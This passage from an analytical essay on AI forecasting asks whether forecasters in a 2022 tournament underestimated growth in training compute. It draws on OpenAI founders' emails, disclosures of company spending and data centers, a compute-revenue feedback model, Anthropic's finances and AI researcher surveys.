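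On 12 July 2017 he sent Musk a plan for OpenAI to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. The plan put the cost at up to $12 million for hardware and $5 million to $6 million for running it over the next year. Spending on hardware would then have to rise exponentially every year. He expected that OpenAI could build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) with less than $10 billion of hardware in total. He also wrote that the world "is used to the comparatively leisurely pace of Moore's Law" and was not prepared for what faster hardware would bring. This view, written five years before the XPT, is close to the neglect hypothesis.

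The sums under discussion grew over the summer. In August Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, noted that co-founders Sutskever and Greg Brockman wanted to raise much more than $100 million, because the data center alone would cost that much. OpenAI later wrote that the founders had concluded they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise.

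These figures are hardware prices, whereas the XPT question was about the cost of a training run, which for GPT-4 was about a twentieth of the hardware price. At that ratio, a $100 million data center corresponds to a $5 million run, well below what the superforecasters expected. Hardware worth $10 billion corresponds to a $500 million run, 2.8 times the $178 million at which the Metaculus question resolved, while the superforecasters' estimate was a fifth of that $178 million. The email would therefore have pushed someone forecasting training costs in 2022 in the right direction, but Cotra had already published a forecast of $1 billion without seeing it.

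Sutskever was also wrong about where the extra compute would come from. He expected deep-learning hardware to become ten times faster each year for four to five years, a gain of 10,000 to 100,000 times. At the 62% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for peak FP16 speed, Nvidia's data-center chips gained about 7 to 11 times over that length of time. Companies had to make up the difference by spending much more than he had planned. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026), Brockman testified that OpenAI's computing costs had risen from about $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026, or about 2.3-fold a year. The 2026 total includes the cost of serving users, but that one year's spending is still five times Sutskever's limit.

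### How long the plans stayed private

The next table sets some of the companies' plans beside what outsiders could read at the time.

| When | Inside the companies | What outsiders could read | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI's founders decide they need billions of dollars a year | Separate papers, with no compiled trend in training compute | March 2019, when OpenAI announced its for-profit company |
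| December 2018 | OpenAI works on a deal to move its computing to Microsoft | OpenAI's own 2018 analysis of the compute trend | July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion |
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 | Cost estimates for GPT-3, AlphaGo Zero and PaLM | March 2023 for the model, with no official compute figure |
| Early 2023 | Anthropic seeks money to spend $1 billion in 18 months | GPT-4, and outside guesses about its cost | April 2023, from the press |
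| Early 2024 | Microsoft and OpenAI discuss a data center costing up to $100 billion | Estimates of GPT-4's compute and cost | March 2024, from the press |
| 2026 | OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on computing | Press reports of about $16 billion in 2025 | May 2026, from Brockman's testimony |

OpenAI kept its general intention to spend heavily secret for about two years. In March 2019, when it announced its for-profit company, it said it would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. By the time of the XPT, outsiders could have known that at least one developer meant to spend on that scale, but not the size or date of any particular training run.

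Outsiders had reason to discount such statements, though. Before OpenAI launched in 2015, Musk urged the other founders to announce a $1 billion funding commitment, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google's spending. They announced $1 billion, but Fortune (2024) reported that the non-profit then raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, roughly a seventh of that sum. Someone who had followed OpenAI closely might well have treated the "billions" of 2019 as another aspiration.

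Anthropic's plan became public in April 2023, five months after the XPT closed. TechCrunch reported that the company, founded by former OpenAI staff, was telling investors it would need a billion dollars over 18 months to build a model ten times as capable as the strongest of the day. Even if training cost only a third of that, it would exceed the $300 million that the superforecasters' median forecasts implied for the largest run in 2050. Anthropic's rough figure for the training compute was around 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of Epoch AI's later estimate for GPT-4. This suggests that even a well-informed competitor may not have known how large OpenAI's latest run had been. Similarly, in 2017 Sutskever could only estimate that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000 graphics chips.

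Since 2024, forecasters have had a weaker excuse in secrecy. The press described the $100 billion project about four years before its planned start, and companies now announce large data centers well before they build them. Forecasters now have to judge how much of what companies announce will get built.

### Did insiders forecast better?

Few insiders left dated forecasts, and those who did seldom answered the questions outsiders were asked, so we can only roughly test whether knowing the laboratories' plans made forecasts more accurate.

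| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, July 2017 | Within three years, robotics solved, a long-standing theorem proved by AI, programming contests won consistently, convincing chatbots | None of the first three by July 2020; GPT-3, then weeks old, could sometimes hold a conversation |
| Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla, January 2018 | Only by joining Tesla could OpenAI reach Google-scale funding within ten years | Microsoft invested $1 billion the next year and billions more later |
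| Musk, December 2018 | OpenAI needs "billions per year immediately", and several hundred million dollars won't be enough | OpenAI trained GPT-3 about 17 months later, for an estimated $4.6 million |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | AI systems reached gold level that month |

Unlike the superforecasters, who expected progress too late, Sutskever expected it too soon. He thought there would be enough compute for AGI in as little as four years and that finding the right algorithm would take another two to four, which gives 2023 to 2025. Knowing his laboratory's plans did not make these dates accurate. Musk and Karpathy understood that compute would be expensive, and Karpathy wrote that it might even be sufficient for AGI. But they misjudged how OpenAI could pay for compute and how far the laboratory could get on a modest budget.

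Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, has described a better forecasting record. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, though he had not foreseen how far ahead coding would get. He traced his view to an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which listed seven factors that matter, including raw compute, the quantity and quality of data, and the length of training. It described clever new methods as mostly unimportant. He dates the document to 2017 but also recalls that GPT-1, which OpenAI published in June 2018, had just come out. His recollections are weaker evidence than the emails, because nobody can check what he would have predicted at the time.

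When Amodei saw the first results on scaling language models in 2019, he thought scaling had about an even chance of working. In an earlier conversation with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), he said he could predict a model's average error very precisely but not when it would learn arithmetic or programming. After GPT-3, he had wondered whether adding other kinds of training would be more efficient than continuing to scale, and the continued gains from scale surprised him.

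### Inside knowledge or prior belief

Insiders who did expect fast progress may have expected it before they saw any laboratory's plans. People who believe in scaling have more reason to join a company that is investing in it, and they would presumably have forecast fast progress wherever they worked.

Amodei's history fits this. He formed his views between 2014 and 2017, starting at the Chinese company Baidu, where his task was to build the best speech-recognition system he could. The system improved consistently as he added layers to the network, trained it for longer and gave it more data. He drew his conclusions from these experiments rather than from knowledge of anyone's budget. He thinks a young academic, whose career depends on clever new ideas, would have been less likely to try them. Later, at OpenAI, he and a group of colleagues were among the first to recognize scaling laws, he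 told the Council on Foreign Relations, and that group left together and became his co-founders at Anthropic. So even within OpenAI, the people who believed in scaling seem to have been a distinct group.

Selection does not explain everything, because Sutskever changed his mind while working at OpenAI. But some of the evidence that persuaded him was public. His July 2017 email cites a Facebook paper on training one image network across 256 graphics chips with almost no loss of efficiency, and a Google project that used about 100 times the usual compute to design a network. An outsider who read both papers could have reached the same conclusion about clusters, though without OpenAI's experience of training a program to play the video game Dota 2.

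Hearing the plans did not convince everyone either. OpenAI told Microsoft that its systems would become far more powerful with more data and computing. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that most people at the company "were very skeptical" before ChatGPT. He didn't say how many of them had heard the details, which weakens the evidence, but his testimony still suggests that outsiders needed more than to be told.

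We also have these emails because OpenAI succeeded and its founders fell out. Laboratories that bet on large computers and failed would have left far fewer public records, which makes early believers in scaling look more reliable than they were as a group.

### The reply that public information was enough

By October 2022 a forecaster could have read OpenAI's 2018 analysis of compute, its January 2020 paper on scaling laws for language models, and Cotra's spending forecast. The argument connecting them was also public. In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous independent writer Gwern argued that neural networks keep absorbing data and compute, generalize better as the problems get harder, and show new abilities as they grow. GPT-3 was more than ten times the size of any earlier network, and the gains had not faded, though many people had expected them to. It was still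 tiny by the standards of the world economy. If the hypothesis was right, developers had a strong reason to spend far more and plenty of room to do so.

GPT-3's results surprised Gwern too, by his own admission. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in 2022 as the XPT was getting under way, he described scaling as still a minority view among deep-learning researchers, many of whom were extremely hostile to it. He recalled that people first responded to the GPT-3 paper by scoffing at the waste. A forecaster without a technical background could therefore find the right argument, but had to prefer it to what most specialists seemed to think. The experts who stayed sceptical had access to the same papers, so I think this was an understandable failure of judgment about whom to believe.

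His own forecasts show how much someone could predict from public information. He suggested that mathematics might be near a sudden breakthrough and noted that AI systems had already solved a Mathematical Olympiad problem, though he attached no probability. He expected $10 million training runs to become ordinary. That was not a forecast of the most expensive run, but it hardly suggests he foresaw runs costing hundreds of millions. He wrongly expected large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to release their models widely. In a later note he called this his most important error and added that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had realized how popular ChatGPT would become.

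The laboratories' private plans explain the forecasts for 2024 better than the later ones, because an undisclosed training run could easily make a two-year forecast too low. After OpenAI's 2019 announcement, however, outsiders had enough public information to doubt that spending would grow by only 8.6% a year until 2050.

### What companies disclose now

Outsiders know more about companies' total computing than they did in 2022, but less about individual training runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) combines the available evidence and describes its estimates as tentative. OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of the data centers it rents, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI uses the power draw of Nvidia's chips to convert the 2025 figure to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. Dividing OpenAI's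 reported 2025 cloud computing spending of $16 billion by plausible rental prices gives a broadly similar answer.

For the other companies the evidence is thinner:

| Developer | Estimated computing at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Published power capacity |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | One known Amazon site, and an OpenAI memo about its rival |
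| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Two well-documented data centers, and reports of others |
| Google DeepMind | Probably under half of Google's 4 million | Google's statement that about half its computing goes to its cloud business |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Probably less than OpenAI | Outside estimates of how Meta divides its chips |

The evidence on Anthropic is inconsistent. The OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, more than 70% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was just over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen late in the year.

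The world had about 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six. OpenAI's share was therefore between 11% and 14%. Epoch AI estimates that all five developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and AI for images, biology or robotics. Someone who assumed that all the chips sold were used for frontier training would therefore probably overestimate the leading developers' compute at least twofold.

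OpenAI's total also leaves the size of its largest run wide open. Suppose its 1.7 million H100 equivalents ran for 90 days at a third of their peak speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. That gives

1.7 × 10⁶ × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × ⅓ × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

or about nine times the training compute of Grok 4. A run that used a twentieth of the chips would only match GPT-4.5. OpenAI also needs chips for experiments and for its users, and it does not publish how it divides them.

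Spending plans still become public partly by accident. Anews' *OpenAI to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026* (2026) described Brockman's figure as previously undisclosed, and he gave it only because he was testifying in Musk's lawsuit.

Private plans may matter less to forecasters if the leading companies come to use most of the world's chips. Epoch AI considers a case where OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their computing power could grow little faster than chip production, which outsiders can track through manufacturers' sales.

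## How visible progress drew investment

A laboratory can spend billions on computing only if somebody pays for it, and people pay more readily after they have seen a model do something useful. *An update on AI's most important number*, from Epoch AI (You and Bye, 2026), describes a "compute feedback loop", in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for compute, and more compute produces better AI. If this loop drove the growth of training budgets, the forecasters of 2022 had a harder task than extending a trend, because to predict the spending they would have had to predict what the models could do, as the private-plans view holds.

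### The loop as three relations

A developer trains a better model. Customers pay to use it, and the publicity reaches investors, who now expect higher returns from the next model and put up capital. The developer buys more compute with the money, and the next model improves. In symbols:

revenue = k × (effective compute)ᵇ

spending on compute = s × revenue + outside capital

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain

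Here k is a constant, s is the share of revenue the developer spends on compute, and b measures how strongly revenue responds to better models. If b were 0.5, a hundredfold increase in effective compute would raise revenue tenfold. Investors' expectations affect spending through outside capital, which arrives before the revenue.

The loop continues only while revenue and outside capital together grow as fast as spending. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on compute, with $6 billion coming from revenue and $4 billion from investors. To spend 3.5 times as much next year (Epoch AI's growth rate for training costs), it needs $35 billion. If revenue only doubles, it covers $12 billion, and investors must provide the other $23 billion, nearly six times what they provided before, which they might do only once or twice.

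Revenue can keep pace with spending without extra money from investors if b is at least about 0.48. At the rates given earlier, spending grows 3.5-fold a year, FLOP per dollar 1.43-fold and algorithmic efficiency 2.7-fold, so effective compute grows 13.5-fold. For revenue to grow 3.5-fold as well, b must equal ln 3.5 / ln 13.5, or 0.48. At that value, each tenfold increase in effective compute triples revenue.

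The trouble for a forecaster is that small differences in b matter a great deal. If spending always grows in step with revenue and the other two rates stay fixed, spending growth settles at

(1.43 × 2.7)^(b/(1 − b)) per year

which is 2.5-fold for b = 0.4 and 7.6-fold for b = 0.6. Nobody could have estimated b that precisely in 2022. Even now the evidence is loose. According to You and Bye, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, which would put b at about 0.43 and then 0.59. Some of that growth came from people adopting models that already existed, and the formula wrongly credits it to better models.

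### How forecasting models treat investment

In Cotra's 2020 model, budgets follow a rising path that she chose in advance, so impressive results cannot raise spending. In Davidson's 2023 extension, spending grows faster once enough important actors "wake up" to AI's economic and strategic potential. Spending had plenty of room to rise because, by Davidson's estimate, systems able to do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to output, while the world was spending roughly $100 billion a year on hardware research and $20 billion on AI software research.

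Davidson did not derive his spending figures from the profits companies could expect, and he called this a significant weakness. If AI companies capture little of the value they create, they could struggle to raise money for training runs much above about $5 billion, even after everyone has seen AI's potential.

Spending also began rising rapidly sooner than his reasoning suggested. He thought this might happen once AI could do a fifth of cognitive tasks, but it happened in 2023, when by his estimate AI could readily do less than 1% of economic tasks.

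Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025) calculates how much is invested in AI. Investment buys effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks. This automation raises output, and some of the extra output is reinvested in AI. Expanding too quickly costs extra, and energy limits can slow the process.

But GATE doesn't derive investment from profit either, because a hypothetical social planner chooses it to maximize the present value of everyone's consumption. Epoch AI chose this approach to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work. The planner counts benefits that no company could charge for, so actual companies might well invest less than the planner does. Users can turn on an option that makes the planner undervalue research, as private firms may do.

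In the standard version, the planner foresees the results of every investment, so a new AI model never surprises it or changes its plans. Another option has uncertain investors, who update their estimates of the compute needed for automation as they see results. This option is closest to Davidson's wake-up, and Epoch AI expects the uncertainty to reduce investment. Participants in the 2022 tournament had neither model, since both appeared after it closed.

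### AlexNet, AlphaGo and ChatGPT

Impressive results attracted money long before AI companies had much to sell. In 2013, the year after AlexNet appeared, Google bought the small company that AlexNet's creators had founded. Money drawn by such results may have contributed to the rapid growth of training runs that followed, but those runs were still small enough for developers to expand without persuading new investors.

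AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 made headlines around the world. But a Go program has no paying customers, and the attention did not keep training budgets rising after AlphaGo Zero.

ChatGPT brought in attention and revenue. OpenAI launched it on 30 November 2022, a month after forecasts in the tournament closed. The company's revenue was $28 million in 2022 and reached an annual rate of $1 billion during 2023.

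Chip sales rose within months. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023 and have since grown about 70% a year. It also reports that the computing power buyers added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, and it links the surge to ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Most of the money came from large technology companies, which build data centers both to use and to rent out. According to a trend fitted by Epoch AI, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew 70% a year from the release of GPT-4 to early 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 for the four largest of these, 84% more than a year earlier, and expects them to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*,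 calculates that including SpaceX, which now owns xAI, could bring the total to $828 billion. Some of this spending pays for warehouses, rockets and ordinary cloud services, so the figures overstate spending on AI.

### Anthropic's compute bill and its revenue

Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, so outsiders can now compare its spending on compute with its revenue. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending grew about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

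The revenue figures come from the company's filing, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* and Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. The amounts for 2024 and the first nine months of 2025 are approximations calculated from the growth rates in those reports.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | $0.43 billion | |
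| 2024 | $0.39 billion | | |
| January to September 2025 | $2.6 billion | $4.4 billion | $1.70 |
| January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $18.8 billion | $0.57 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion | just under $0.60 |

Anthropic spent more on compute in 2023 than it earned in all of 2024. At that stage, the cycle of progress and investment depended on investors' expectations. In 2025 the company still spent $1.70 on compute for each dollar of revenue. By 2026 its revenue exceeded its compute spending, though it also has staff and other costs.

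The balance shifted back a little in the most recent quarter. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, while its compute spending rose by around 60%, if earlier press reports of a $6 billion bill for the second quarter were right. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. (Its much larger net loss came mostly from changes in the accounting value of its notes and derivatives.) Revenue growth of 47% a quarter is still 4.6-fold a year, so this one quarter doesn't show that the loop is failing.

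The larger risk is Anthropic's $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. To pay for them, the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, but demand for its coding tools may be approaching saturation.

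Lenders have so far accepted that risk. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to the programme. Lenders arranged much of that debt before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. In the largest deal, a company created for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments repay the debt.

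Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees part of the payments on $30 billion of that sum. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no guarantee, is repaid last, and pays 8.5%. Lenders are therefore willing to bet directly on Anthropic's growth, but only for a small part of the total and at a higher interest rate. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. I find that persuasive for the next year or two, but a guarantee from the chip supplier is weaker evidence of confidence than money from an investor who isn't selling anything.

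### Would extrapolation have been enough?

The compute used in the largest training runs grew no faster after ChatGPT's release than before it, which suggests that ChatGPT did not change the trend. It grew 4.5-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training before it released ChatGPT, and 3.9-fold a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4. The difference is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. Hardware growth looks similarly steady. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the performance of leading machines doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025.

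A forecaster who knew GPT-4's training compute in March 2023 could have extended the earlier 4.5-fold annual growth, without any theory of revenue or investors, and predicted about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP for July 2025. Grok 4 used 5.0 × 10²⁶, so the forecast would have been too high by a factor of only 1.4.

The 2023 surge in investment appears in the world's total supply of chips. Companies bought them to serve users, to catch up with OpenAI and to run systems unrelated to frontier models. The loop between progress and investment clearly enlarged the AI industry, but the compute used in the largest training run stayed near its earlier trend.

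Extrapolation also predicted capital spending better than professional analysts did. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four largest spenders invested about $250 billion in 2024. Two years of growth at 70% would bring that to $723 billion. The 70% rate comes from a fit that includes early 2026, and the analysts may have counted a slightly different group of companies, but different definitions are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Progress had been visibly drawing investment for three years by then, yet the analysts' January estimate was a third below their July one.

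Defenders of the feedback explanation can reply that the trend continued only because the loop kept paying for it. A straight line on a logarithmic chart requires a much larger sum each year, and the people who paid at one stage could not have paid at the next. If the cost of the largest run had grown 3.5-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million in 2022, it would reach about $6 billion in 2026. At GPT-4's ratio of purchase price to training cost, the hardware would cost $120 billion. No investor would have bought that for a company earning $28 million a year. (Known runs have fallen behind this path, so the required sum has been smaller in practice.)

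This account of the cause is probably right. Spending can stall while nobody is earning much from the models, as it did from 2017 to 2020, when the cost of the most expensive known training run fell. In 2022 it was therefore reasonable to give a substantial probability to another stall, because anyone who expected the trend to continue had to believe that customers would eventually appear.

It does not excuse the forecasts that people made. The superforecasters predicted that training costs would grow 8.6% a year. Combined with their own slow rates of improvement in chip prices and algorithms, that implies a b of about 0.12, at which a tenfold increase in effective compute would raise revenue by a third. A forecaster could hold that view, but it left almost no room for AI to become a profitable business within 28 years.

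ChatGPT also doesn't excuse their low figure for 2024, because OpenAI paid for GPT-4's training with money it raised before releasing ChatGPT.

Still, the loop helps to explain why the same people underestimated both spending and test scores. Someone who doubts that models will improve will also expect them to earn little revenue and therefore attract small budgets, which seems to confirm that they will not improve. The surest way to avoid this circular reasoning is to compare the budget forecast with past budget growth before predicting how good the models will be.

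### Limits to further growth

Sustaining the loop now takes sums that are large even for the world economy. Epoch AI expected total AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If OpenAI and Anthropic come to use most of the world's chips, capital spending would have to more than double each year to keep their compute growing fourfold a year, even allowing for better chips. If spending doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy, which is the outcome GATE was built to explore.

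The technology companies are already running short of their own cash. Since GPT-4, their capital spending has grown 70% a year, while the cash from their operations has grown 23% a year. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending would overtake operating cash around the third quarter, though not until 2027 at Alphabet and Meta. Those two companies reached that point sooner. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in, and Microsoft was the only one of the five companies that did not.

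Any further growth in this spending has to be funded from savings, borrowing or new shares. On 30 October 2026 the Nasdaq index fell 2.9%, partly because investors worried about the spending and partly because the chipmaker Intel gave a weak forecast. One day's fall is weak evidence of whether investors will keep lending.

Money also buys less when chips are scarce. Epoch AI found that advanced packaging (joining the processor to its memory) and high-bandwidth memory held back AI chip production in 2025, while the processors did not. By May 2026 the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% in the year. In the three relations, this lowers FLOP per dollar and cancels part of the increase in spending. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late. Supply can still expand quickly in places. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing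 power of the Google chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Electricity is cheap compared with the equipment that uses it. A typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and equip and only $0.9 billion a year to operate. Power is a limit because developers run short of sites that already have permits and a large grid connection, which take time to obtain. So far developers have found such sites, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. OpenAI forecasts that it will have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. At $38 billion per gigawatt, adding those 8 or more gigawatts would cost over $300 billion.

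Serving customers competes with training for the same chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how Anthropic capped usage at peak hours and scheduled training around them to reduce costs. A popular model brings in money for a larger training run but also uses chips that the run would need. This may be one reason the largest known training run has not grown since Grok 4, even though the companies' total spending has. If capital spending stayed flat, the stock of computing would still grow for years, because companies would keep buying chips and each new generation would do more work per dollar.

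## How AI researchers rated hardware as a driver of progress

Only a few AI specialists answered the tournament's questions about compute, but surveys have asked much larger groups of AI researchers what drove past progress and when they expect machines to match people. If these researchers thought hardware mattered little, then even the people who train models overlooked compute. But if they rated hardware highly and still gave late dates, something other than overlooking compute must explain those dates.

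### Who answered, and when they expected human-level AI

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, each time emailing people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. It asked them when there would be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions in the first three rounds as nearly identical.

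Grace, Salvatier and colleagues published the survey's first results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The third round, in October 2023, was the largest, with 2,778 responses, according to Grace, Stewart and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Baobao Zhang, Michael Horowitz and colleagues ran a separate survey in late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Their definition was looser, requiring machines to do only "every or almost every" human task.

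| Survey | Researchers invited | Responses | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, mid-2016 | Authors at two conferences, NIPS (later NeurIPS) and ICML, in 2015 | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, late 2019 | NeurIPS or ICML authors of 2018 | 524 of 2,652 (20%) | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, mid-2022 | A random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors of 2021 | 738 of about 4,271 (17%) | 2060 (first reported as 2059) |
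| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Authors at six AI conferences and journals in 2022 | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Authors at the same six in 2023 | 2,052 of 19,874 (10%), of whom 1,580 counted | 2042 |

Low response rates matter less if the people who reply resemble those who don't. In the 2016 survey, respondents and non-respondents differed little in background, though respondents had spent fewer years in the field (8.6 on average, compared with 11.1). In the 2023 survey, researchers from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as the other respondents.

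A more serious problem for our question is that the surveys probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, who were the most likely to know how fast training budgets were growing. Portfolio notes that this probably happened in the fourth round, because those companies now publish less. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in universities.

### Imagining half as much of each input

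AI Impacts had respondents imagine that one input to AI research had been scarcer over the past decade, then asked them, "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?" An answer of 0% means no difference, and 100% means no progress at all.

Respondents to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) imagined half as much of each of four inputs. For the cost of computing, they instead read that hardware had become 20 times cheaper over the last *n* years and imagined that it had become only 5 times cheaper, a change described in the question as "around half as far on a log scale". The published survey includes the wording and the median answers.

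| Input | What respondents imagined | Median loss of progress, 2022 | Position in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of computing | A 5-fold fall instead of a 20-fold one | 60% | Largest loss |
| Training data | Half the effort to make datasets larger and more available | 50% | In between |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress, such as insights coming half as often | 50% | Among the two smallest |
| Funding | Half as much, in universities and companies | 35% | In between |
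| Researcher effort | Half as much, such as 500 researchers instead of 1,000 | 25% | Among the two smallest |

We can compare only the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds. The 2017 paper mentions questions about inputs but reports no results for them, and Portfolio's article on the fourth survey covers dates and risks instead. Grace, Stewart and colleagues chart the 2023 answers and describe their order in words.

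AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of questions, so the number who answered this one is smaller than the totals above. The 2022 results don't include that number, but a few hundred is a reasonable guess, because the questions about a possible intelligence explosion drew 339 to 386 answers in 2022 and 281 to 299 in 2023.

AI researchers rated cheaper computing as the top driver of progress in both surveys. Algorithms fell from joint second place to the bottom two. ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between the surveys and may have made scale look more important than new methods. Chance could also explain part of the change, because individual answers varied widely.

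Some respondents probably misunderstood the question, since many more of them answered exactly 0% or 100% in 2023 than Grace and colleagues expected. Grace and colleagues thought the fairly even ratings counted against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of progress. That inference is doubtful, because "half as much" means a different amount for each input.

### How much compute the question removes

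At constant spending, if hardware had become 5 times cheaper instead of 20, developers would have had a quarter of the compute, a loss of 0.6 OOM. Halving funding would have halved their compute, a loss of 0.3 OOM, if they had cut everything in proportion. If progress depended on the logarithm of compute, a researcher who answered 60% to the hardware question should have answered 30% to the funding question. The median answer to the funding question was 35%, and funding also pays for people and data. These researchers therefore seem to have thought that extra money and cheaper chips contributed about equally to progress for each unit of compute they bought.

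But 60% is surprisingly high. Between AlexNet in 2012 and GPT-3 in 2020, the training compute of the largest models grew about 660,000-fold, or 5.8 orders of magnitude. Losing 0.6 orders of magnitude would remove about a tenth of that growth, so even someone who credited compute with all of AI's progress would have answered about 10%.

One explanation is that respondents treated the falling price of chips as if it were the growth of compute itself. If so, they would have assumed that halving the rate of price decline would roughly halve the growth of compute, which would make an answer near 60% reasonable. These researchers would have thought compute was important but overlooked that most of its growth came from larger budgets, which is a form of compute neglect.

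The ratings may have other explanations. University researchers with fixed grants depend on falling hardware prices, and may have been thinking of ordinary research rather than record training runs. Respondents may also have assumed that companies would have spent less if chips had been worse. We can't tell from the survey which of these explanations is right.

The funding question doesn't settle the matter, because it halves the amount of money and not its rate of growth. If spending grows 2.4-fold a year, halving it is equivalent to a delay of less than ten months. A question comparable to the hardware one would have asked respondents to imagine that spending had grown half as much on a logarithmic scale. Over ten years, that means growth of about 80-fold instead of about 6,300-fold.

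| Change imagined | Training compute after ten years, compared with what happened |
|---|---|
| Half the funding (asked) | 2 times less |
| Computing 5 times cheaper instead of 20 times (asked) | 4 times less |
| Spending grows half as far on a log scale (not asked) | 80 times less |

Even the largest change in compute that respondents considered was therefore small compared with the change needed to test their views on budgets. Their answers show that they valued hardware, but are weak evidence of whether they had noticed how fast spending was rising.

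### High ratings and late dates

In the summer of 2022, researchers rated cheaper computing above every other input to AI progress, yet they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at everything only by around 2060. This is evidence against the simplest way of overlooking compute, in which forecasters expect slow progress because they think hardware matters little.

Researchers who credited hardware for the past decade's progress may still have overlooked future growth in compute. They could have expected chip prices to stop falling, budgets to stop growing, or extra compute to bring smaller gains. AI Impacts asked for dates but not how much compute or spending respondents expected by then, so we cannot test how their forecasts would change with the true figures.

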